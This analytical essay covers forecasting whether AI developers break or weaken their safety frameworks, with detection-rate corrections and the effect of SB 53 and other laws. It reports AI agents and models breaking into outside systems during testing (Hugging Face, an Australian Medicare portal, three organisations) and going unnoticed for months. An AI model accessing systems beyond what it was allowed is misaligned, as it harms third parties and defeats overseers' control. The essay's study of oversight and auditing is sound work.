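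Anthropic made a similar but smaller change in May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3. Version 2.2 removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic explained that the main danger was large numbers of people getting past a model's filters, and that few employees could steal a model. That may be correct, but the company reached this conclusion just as the stricter standard was about to apply.

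The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) suggests that Anthropic isn't an exception. The institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI, publishes the Index twice a year. For the summer edition, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey that five of them answered. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts graded each company in each area from A to F, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades.

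Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got failing grades. The Index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided promises to pause unilaterally, some of them by making the promise depend on competitors. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks generally, and the institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change.

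A forecaster can't turn these grades into probabilities of failure. The experts judged everything a company does, not only whether it kept its promises, so Anthropic's grade stayed at C+ from the previous edition despite its dropping its promise to pause, and it also had the highest grade for its safety framework. The grades also leave out OpenAI's pauses in August and September because of the cut-off date.

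The finding about the four companies is more useful. In December 2025, METR counted eight frameworks with conditions for halting development. If all four companies' frameworks were among them, half the developers with such a promise have weakened it, although some may have done so before the count. Known breaches of a halting rule are much rarer, and the closest candidate is OpenAI's continued work on Astra in August.

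### How much the count changes the estimate

Suppose that the three failures in the earlier illustrative record of 12 developer-years were all breaches, and that the same developers also weakened five promises. If the forecaster counts only breaches, the rate formula gives a 24% chance that a developer commits at least one in the next year. Counting the weakened promises as well brings the record to eight failures and raises the chance of at least one failure to 1 − (12/13)^8.5, or about 49%.

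The number of revisions also depends on what counts as one. Anthropic published eight new versions of its policy between October 2024 and July 2026, and some of the changes made it stricter. A workable test is whether the new text allows something the old text forbade. Version 2.0 counts under this test because it raised the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic had just reported finishing one set of evaluations three days late, so the change also made such lapses less likely to appear in later records. Version 2.1 added a threshold for weapons but dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance.

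By this test, each of the first four revisions weakened something, but only version 3.0 removed the general promise to stop. If a forecaster counted only changes that serious, and only one of the five revisions in the illustrative record qualified, her estimate would be 30% instead of 49%.

### Forecasting breach and revision separately

Whether the 24% or the 49% is the right number depends on the purpose, but a forecaster can avoid choosing between them by using a method from medical statistics. A patient who dies of a heart attack can no longer die of cancer, so researchers treat the two causes of death as competing outcomes and estimate the chance of each happening first. Similarly, a developer can't break a promise it has already dropped, so the forecaster can estimate the chance that it breaks the promise first and the chance that it drops it first.

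If the forecast covers a single promise and any revision removes that promise, the developer has about a 49% chance of breaking or dropping it within a year. Three of the eight recorded events were breaches, so the forecaster can assign three-eighths of that chance to a breach and the rest to a revision. Out of 1,000 such promises, developers would break about 185, drop 309 and leave 506 in place.

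Some developers that drop a promise will never do what it prohibited. The table is based on the assumption, again for illustration, that half of those that drop one do what it prohibited within the year.

| Question about the next year | What counts as yes | Out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Will the developer break the promise while it is in force? | Breaches | 185 |
| Will the developer drop the promise before breaking it? | Revisions | 309 |
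| Will the developer do what today's text forbids? | Breaches and half of the revisions | About 340 |
| Will the promise fail to last the year? | Breaches and revisions | 494 |

A customer who wants to know whether a developer follows its own rules needs the first answer. A government deciding whether it can rely on voluntary promises instead of a law needs the fourth. Someone mainly worried about a dangerous release needs the third. The illustrative question about OpenAI in 2027 is of this third kind, because it uses the framework's text as it stood on 1 December 2026. A panel could estimate all four if its members gave separate probabilities for a breach, for a revision, and for the forbidden conduct following a revision.

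The first row is lower than the earlier 24% because some developers drop the promise before they would have broken it. The 24% is meant to estimate how often developers would break promises they couldn't change, but it does so only if breaches and revisions are unrelated, which they probably aren't. Under the go-ahead rule, a developer revises a promise when it would otherwise be tempted to break it. If it couldn't revise, it would break some of those promises instead, and the chance of a breach could be well above 24%. We can't tell how far above from records of whether a breach or a revision came first, because nobody sees what a developer would have done if it couldn't revise the promise.

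## How many failures stay hidden?

The rate formula counts only the failures that outsiders know about. The detection probability, s, is the chance that a failure becomes publicly known. Two forecasters who agree about every known case can still give very different estimates if one puts s at 0.9 and the other at 0.2.

The value of s may be high, because journalists and watchdogs follow the leading developers closely, former staff talk, and companies report some failures themselves, as Anthropic did with its late evaluations. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) take the opposite view in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, arguing that the public knows about the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models only because the companies chose to disclose them. Their claim is too strong for the attack on Hugging Face, whose own security team noticed it, but it fits Anthropic's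 case well.

### Who can see a failure

While a company is training a model or using it internally, usually only its staff and monitoring software observe what happens. Contracted evaluators tend to arrive later. Until recently, they often tested only the final version, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Such a test can't show what an earlier version did inside the company, or whether the company's monitors covered every use of it.

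Regulators see what the law requires a company to report and whatever else they can get by asking. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November and alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The public sees the product, the safety report and anything someone discloses.

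The value of s therefore depends on the kind of failure. Anyone can see that a safety report is late. When the invented developer Larkfield released a model with a filter that no outsider had tested, its staff knew, but its customers couldn't. If a model crosses a threshold and nobody recognises it at the time, the failure may stay unknown until someone repeats the tests with better tools.

A developer that grades itself can miss failures because nobody looks for them. Anthropic had 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and it began searching them for break-ins only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It later acknowledged it could have reviewed its records more thoroughly. Anthropic has also admitted to investors that it noticed some accelerations in its research only after they occurred. Even when staff do look, they have to interpret rules their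 own company wrote, and if they decide a rule didn't apply, they have no failure to record.

### Delays in 2026

Two cases show how long a developer can take to notice what its models did and to tell anyone. In one, Claude models got into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. In the other, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The dates come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

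| | Event | Developer found it | Developer told those affected | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI and Medicare | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September |

Anthropic took roughly three to four months to notice the earliest incidents, then six days to publish. OpenAI took up to eight weeks to notice and another four to send an email to a mailbox that the agency checked once a day. OpenAI attributed the delay in sending the email to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

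Outsiders would probably not have filled these gaps. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

It isn't clear that a safety commitment applied in either case. Anthropic named none in its account, and Australian ministers asked whether OpenAI had broken the law, not whether it had broken its own framework. So a forecaster shouldn't count these cases as failures. They are still evidence about s, because a company that overlooks a break-in for months could also fail to notice that someone forgot to switch on a safeguard.

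Delay on its own distorts the estimate only slightly. In the illustrative record of six developers watched for two years each, if every failure took exactly three months to surface, failures from the last three months would not be visible yet. That would leave 10.5 developer-years of usable observation instead of 12, and the estimated one-year chance of failure would rise from 24% to 27%. But the known delays come only from failures that have surfaced, so the typical delay may be longer, and some failures may never surface.

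### Correcting the rate

If outsiders learn of each failure with probability s, known failures arrive at s times the true rate. Watching developers for T years with this imperfect view gives as much information as watching them perfectly for sT years. The forecaster can therefore replace T with sT in the rate formula:

> 1 − (sT/(sT+h))^(k+0.5)

With three known failures, 12 developer-years and s = 0.5, the chance that a developer fails in the next year is 1 − (6/7)^3.5, or about 42%, compared with 24% when s = 1. The table gives the result for other values of s, and for 12 developer-years with no known failures.

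| s | Equivalent years of perfect observation | Chance of failure, three known | Chance of failure, none known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 24% | 4% |
| 0.75 | 9 | 31% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 42% | 7% |
| 0.25 | 3 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 88% | 26% |

The last column matters for promises to halt a model. The record contains few or no agreed breaches of these promises, which is reassuring only if someone would probably have noticed a breach.

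A forecaster who is unsure about s should calculate the chance for each plausible value of s and average those chances, rather than average the values of s first. If she thinks 0.25 and 0.75 are equally likely, the average chance is 47%, compared with 42% for s = 0.5, because low values of s raise the estimate more than high values reduce it.

The correction applies to the chance that a failure happens. If the question is whether a failure will happen and become known, the forecaster must also multiply h by s, which cancels the correction and returns the answer to 24%. The illustrative question about OpenAI in 2027 is partly of this kind, because it counts safeguards as out of operation only if OpenAI, a court or a regulator says so.

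### Why the public record can't supply s

A true rate of 0.25 failures per developer-year with s = 1 predicts three known failures in 12 developer-years, as does a rate of 0.5 with s = 0.5 or a rate of 2.5 with s = 0.1. A longer record would let us estimate the rate of known failures more precisely, but we still couldn't estimate the true rate and s separately.

OpenAI's search of its own records gives a rough idea of how low s can be. When OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the public knew of no other such incident at the company. By November the company had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and California's attorney general called the attack "one of 80 known incidents", as Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports. If most of the 80 happened before the search began, the public had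 known of only about one in 80.

The detection probability for deliberate breaches is probably much higher than one in 80, so that figure shouldn't go straight into the formula. An agent can misbehave without anyone noticing, but a decision to release a model without its safeguards involves several people, any of whom might disclose it. Forgotten safeguards and unrecognised crossings are more comparable to agent misbehaviour.

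The count could also be too high, because five of the nine documented failures in the earlier table are alleged or disputed. If one of the three failures in the illustrative record turned out not to be a failure, the estimated chance of failure would fall from 24% to 18%, or from 42% to 32% with s = 0.5.

The California case could badly mislead a forecaster. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it kept its experiments under strict control. No court has tested the allegation. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major developer has found. Even if the state wins, that wouldn't show that each of the 80 incidents broke a commitment.

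People who look harder for failures probably find more real ones and also make more accusations that don't hold up.

### What independent checks have found

A forecaster could borrow a method ecologists use to estimate how many animals they haven't seen. They catch, mark and release some animals, then later check how many in a second catch have marks. Suppose auditors find six failures at a group of developers and the public record lists four, two of which the auditors also found. The public record includes two of the auditors' six, so s is about one third, and dividing the four public failures by s gives a true total of about 12.

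The method assumes that the two searches are independent. If auditors start from press reports, the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too low. The estimate will also be too low if some failures are hard to find in either search. Nobody appears to have published a list of failures from inside developers that would allow this calculation, but several kinds of outside access could eventually produce one.

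An audit could reveal hidden failures if the auditors saw enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a rigorous check of a developer's safety claims and practices by a third party with deep access to non-public information. It describes four levels of assurance. As of January 2026, the best practice reached only the first level, where auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

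METR's work comes closest to such an audit. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned Anthropic's February risk report, METR drew on five redacted passages, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. It found the report's argument inadequate and expected Anthropic to change the public version. But reviewing a company's argument can't reveal failures that the company left out or never noticed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* went further, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. It assessed the risk from misaligned agents inside the companies, but didn't check whether the companies kept each promise in their frameworks.

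Evaluators embedded in a company have a better chance of finding something nobody told them to look for. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits.

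Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic funds Accenture's evaluation work and already runs a joint business group with it, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own programme with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at the company, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to examine OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

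The limits on access are a serious problem for anyone trying to estimate s. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo's team can speak to. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an outside researcher says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI responded that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

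The programme is now itself a disputed case. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised embedded evaluators with employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that their access falls short of that promise. He hopes the pilot will lead to something stronger, so a lenient forecaster could wait before counting it as a failure.

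So far, these arrangements have produced little evidence about hidden breaches. METR's main published result from inside Anthropic is about how fast AI is speeding up research. The OpenAI reports are still to come. In an earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack, the investigators had only six days on site and left much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's.

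Whistleblowers can reveal failures that evaluators never examine. The dispute over OpenAI's pledge of computing power, for example, became public because six people familiar with the team spoke to a journalist. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. At OpenAI, Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with staff only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to disclose that it declined.

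Fear can keep staff from disclosing failures. OpenAI fired three employees in October, and two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes one, Mikita Balesni, as writing that former colleagues "are afraid to speak". OpenAI disputes this account and cites violations of its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, a forecaster should probably lower s for failures at OpenAI that only its staff can see.

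Incident reports require the least effort from outsiders but depend most on the developer. OpenAI published a reporting framework on 16 September with its first six reports. The Medicare case wasn't among them, although the company had known about it for at least a month. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that cases affecting third parties go on a "Slow Track". Public databases can't fill such gaps when they rely on what companies have already announced. The OECD incident monitor's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated a month after Anthropic published its own account.

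### When better detection looks like worse conduct

As with the go-ahead rule, better detection can make the public record look worse even when developers behave better. Suppose twelve developers commit six failures in one year and five in the next, while s, the share of failures that become public, rises from one third to three fifths. The public then learns of two failures in the first year and three in the second.

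The correction can recover the real trend if the forecaster uses a separate s for each year. The first year counts as four developer-years of perfect observation and the second as 7.2, so the estimated rate falls from 0.5 to about 0.42.

She should also record each failure under the date it happened. Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's disclosure, so the two announcements came nine days apart even though Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures so close together "do not establish an industry pattern".

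If a search of old records adds two failures to the count, the forecaster also has to raise s for the period when they happened. Otherwise she corrects for the same hidden failures twice, by counting them and by assuming that they are still missing.

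## Do laws and outside scrutiny lower the probability?

Until 2026, no American law specifically required an AI developer to follow its own safety framework. California now has such a law, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and the European Union has a looser version. A forecaster who thinks these laws work would give less weight to failures from before 2026, since developers had less to lose then. A forecaster who doubts they work would expect developers to word their promises more carefully but otherwise behave as before.

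### What the laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that build very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires them to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how they handle catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to comply with its own framework.

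With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments under the framework. It may not mislead the public about whether it follows the framework. If unauthorised access to a model or loss of control over it causes injury or damage, the developer generally has 15 days to tell the state. The limit is 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Fortune (2026).

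SB 53 lets each developer decide what to promise. A developer can also change its promises at any time, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows the text of California's law and also requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. They must report an incident within 72 hours.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The duty to write and follow a framework comes from a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign. Signatories can point to the code as evidence that they comply with the Act. A signatory that ignored its framework wouldn't automatically break the law, but it would have to show in some other way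 that it had reduced the risks.

| Law | Must a developer follow its own framework? | In force | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU, AI Act | Only indirectly, through the code | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

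The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. Thezvi puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The European fine is more serious because it can reach 3% of the previous year's revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, so a fine in 2026 could reach about $138 million. Its revenue in the 12 months to September 2026 was about $35 billion, and 3% of that is just over $1 billion.

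### The claims against OpenAI

The Midas Project has publicly accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 over several releases, beginning with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The dispute over that model is about whether OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required measures against misaligned behaviour for every model rated High in cybersecurity. If it did, OpenAI violated SB 53 by releasing this one without them.

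*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied. OpenAI argued that the model needed those measures only if it could also work independently for long periods, and said that indirect tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no evidence that it could. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

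The second set of claims, from September, relies on OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, in which the company says it will assess each new model for four risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The model gets a tier from one to three for each risk, and each tier requires certain safeguards. But OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

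OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance and pointed to its Preparedness Framework. That is a weak answer on loss of control, because the Midas Project says the framework has no assessment for that risk.

OpenAI could have a better defence. The four risks match those in the EU's code, under which developers send the European Commission a confidential report on each model. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers in those reports without publishing them. If so, it kept its promise to assign them, but it would still have to explain why it left them out of its public reports in California.

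If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, that was at least a lapse, and it would be a breach if the correct tier required safeguards that Astra didn't have. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million, or $12 million if each missing tier counted separately. No penalty for any of these releases has become public.

### Older laws and the share prospectus

Breaking a safety promise can also expose a company to penalties under laws against deceiving customers and investors, even if the promise isn't in a framework. California sued OpenAI in November under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public-nuisance law. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and secure testing were misleading because the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The Unfair Competition Law also covers "unlawful" practices, so the state can use it to pursue violations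 of other statutes.

California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If each of the 80 known incidents counted as one violation, OpenAI's two corporate entities would owe a total of only $400,000. But courts can count violations differently. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, counting each misleading communication about its pelvic mesh as a violation. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices, and a court order to change those practices could cost more than the penalties.

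The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It opened the inquiry before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) explains the two tests the FTC could apply. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters, and a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. Telling business customers that agents run in isolated environments could be deceptive if the environments weren't isolated. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

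The FTC hasn't said which products or claims it is examining. By 7 October, Brinsa had seen no report that the agency had sent its formal demands for documents. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order and fine the company for violating it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012, after the FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises, and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the order. A forecaster looking twelve months ahead should therefore expect little direct punishment from the FTC.

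Selling shares creates a larger and faster risk. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a company's registration statement was false or misleading about something important when it took effect. They don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. For example, if a company sold $50 billion of shares and the price dropped by 10% when the public learned that a safeguard described in the filing never existed, investors could claim up to $5 billion, which is 5,000 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

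This liability may already have made Anthropic disclose more. A warning can mislead investors if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. That could explain why Anthropic admitted in November that it had already missed accelerations in its research.

But investors can sue only over what the filing says or leaves out. If Anthropic sincerely describes a safety policy and abandons it a year later, the original statement wasn't false. A company can also protect itself by promising less. Thezvi thinks Anthropic's filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That wording may reflect legal caution as well as the company's intentions, since its lawyers had good reason to remove anything that sounded like a guarantee.

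### Would a developer behave differently?

Legal risk can affect the go-ahead rule by changing the cost of a discovered breach and the chance of discovery. In the earlier illustration, a developer had a 60% chance of going ahead with a breach when outsiders had a 30% chance of discovering it. If one unit in that illustration is $100 million, a discovered breach costs the developer $2 billion. Adding a $1 million fine would lower the chance of going ahead by less than 0.02 percentage points. A European fine of $1 billion would lower it to 45%. Raising the chance of discovery from 30% to 50%, with no fine, would lower it to 40%.

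The best argument for SB 53 is that it forces companies to disclose more. It protects whistleblowers, and it makes failing to report on a required assessment a violation in itself. California's investigation shows that a legal demand can bring out more than a company discloses publicly. OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to the state after publicly disclosing only 27. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's allegation that the company still withheld details of the incidents.

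Lawmakers also weakened the parts of SB 53 that would have revealed the most. The California Legislature's analysis of the final amendments lists these changes:

- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost their protection as whistleblowers.
- Some kinds of incident count only if they cause harm.
- Risk assessments of models that a company uses internally go to the state in summary and stay confidential.
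- The ban on misleading statements exempts those that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

The change to internal assessments matters most for hidden failures, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. The good-faith exemption could protect a company that wrongly but reasonably claims to have followed an ambiguous framework.

Enforcement has been uneven. California sued OpenAI four months after the Hugging Face attack, which is fast for a case of this kind. The Midas Project's claim about GPT-5.3-Codex, which involved no known harm, had led to no public action after nine months. Developers could conclude that the state will overlook a broken safety commitment unless it leads to a high-profile accident.

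California also depends on these companies. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI brought the state $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The state sued OpenAI anyway, which is some evidence that this dependence doesn't protect the companies from enforcement. His office may also act faster in future, because the attorney general had announced plans a year earlier to hire an AI expert and technical investigators, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

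A more lasting problem is that SB 53 punishes a developer for breaching a promise but not for weakening it. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, describes the law's demands as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", along with being honest about the plan and not violating it. A company's lawyers will therefore prefer to write that it "may" do something rather than that it "will". Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. It gave other reasons, and the timing proves little, but a change like this is what we would expect if the law encourages developers to revise their promises.

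The law may be weaker still when a developer splits its commitments between two documents. OpenAI describes its public Frontier Governance Framework as "focused on specific regulatory obligations", but its rule requiring it to halt development is in the Preparedness Framework. If a court treated only the first as the framework that SB 53 makes binding, OpenAI could break its halt rule without violating that part of the law. Nobody has tested this, and a court might decide that the first document incorporates the second. A forecaster should check which document contains a promise before assuming that the law applies to it.

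### What a sound comparison would need

Comparing the number of failures before and after January 2026 provides almost no evidence about the law's effect, because much else changed at the same time. The earlier table of documented failures lists five for 2025 and two for 2026, and the missing risk tiers would add one or three more, depending on how one counts them.

A developer that weakens a promise may commit fewer breaches without behaving any better, so researchers should judge both periods against the same old text. They should use versions from before 29 September 2025, when the governor signed SB 53, because companies could have started rewriting their promises as soon as they knew the law was coming. The old frameworks are public, so the main task left is checking the companies' conduct against them.

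Anyone estimating the effect of SB 53 would also need a comparison group that faced the same pressures without the law. The leading American developers are all large enough for the law to cover them, and Chinese developers differ in too many other ways. It might be better to compare the promises in each company's framework with promises it made elsewhere, such as the White House commitment to mark AI-generated content. But a company might move staff from those other promises to the ones in its framework, which would make the law look more effective than it was.

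The third requirement is to correct for the detection probability, since the law is supposed to bring more failures to light. Suppose researchers watch ten developers for a year before the law and a year after. Known failures to keep promises rise from four to five for promises covered by the law, and from three to six for the comparison promises. If known failures had also doubled for the covered promises, there would have been eight, so the law seems to have prevented 38% of them even though the count rose.

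If the law also raised the share of failures that become public from 40% to 60%, while that share stayed at 40% for the comparison promises, then the true number of failures under the law fell from 10 to about 8. The trend would have raised it to 20, so in that case the law prevented 58% of the expected failures.

With so few failures, even this careful estimate would be nearly useless, because its 90% range would run from a 92% reduction to a doubling. Ten times as many failures would narrow the range to reductions of 31% to 75%, but there may not be that many clear cases for years.

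The current evidence meets none of the three requirements. Several promises have changed, nobody has assembled a comparison group, and the detection probability is a guess. The Hugging Face attack brought so much scrutiny in mid-2026 that the effect of that scrutiny is hard to separate from the law's. OpenAI's pauses came after the attack and not in January, when SB 53 took effect, which suggests that scandal had more influence than the law. But the law might have made the scandal more threatening to the company.

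### Adjusting an estimate in the meantime

For now, a forecaster can justify only a small reduction, and only for a clear promise that the law covers and that outsiders would notice being broken. Suppose she thinks the law is equally likely to have no effect or to cut the rate of such breaches by a third. The illustrative record of three failures in 12 developer-years gave a 24% chance that a developer fails in the next year. Cutting the rate by a third lowers that to 17%, so her estimate should be the average of the two, about 21%. The reduction should be smaller if the record includes failures from after the law took effect, because those already reflect the law's effect.

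She shouldn't lower her estimate of the chance of a revision, and she may need to raise it. In the earlier example of 1,000 promises, developers broke 185 and dropped 309 within a year. If the law prevented a third of the breaches but developers dropped those promises instead, they would break about 124 and drop about 370. Developers would obey their current rules more often, but the same number of promises would last the year.

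The forecaster has little reason to change her estimate because of the law for breaches that only staff can see, until someone shows that whistleblowers or investigators are finding them. New York's law will soon add another enforcer, but its fines are similar. The claim about the missing risk tiers is probably the best early test of whether California will enforce the framework rule itself, because the promise is specific and a breach could be found without an accident. If the state penalises OpenAI over it, the forecaster should lower her estimate for similar promises, even if the fine is trivial. If the state examines the claim and takes no action, she should think it more likely that the law has no effect.
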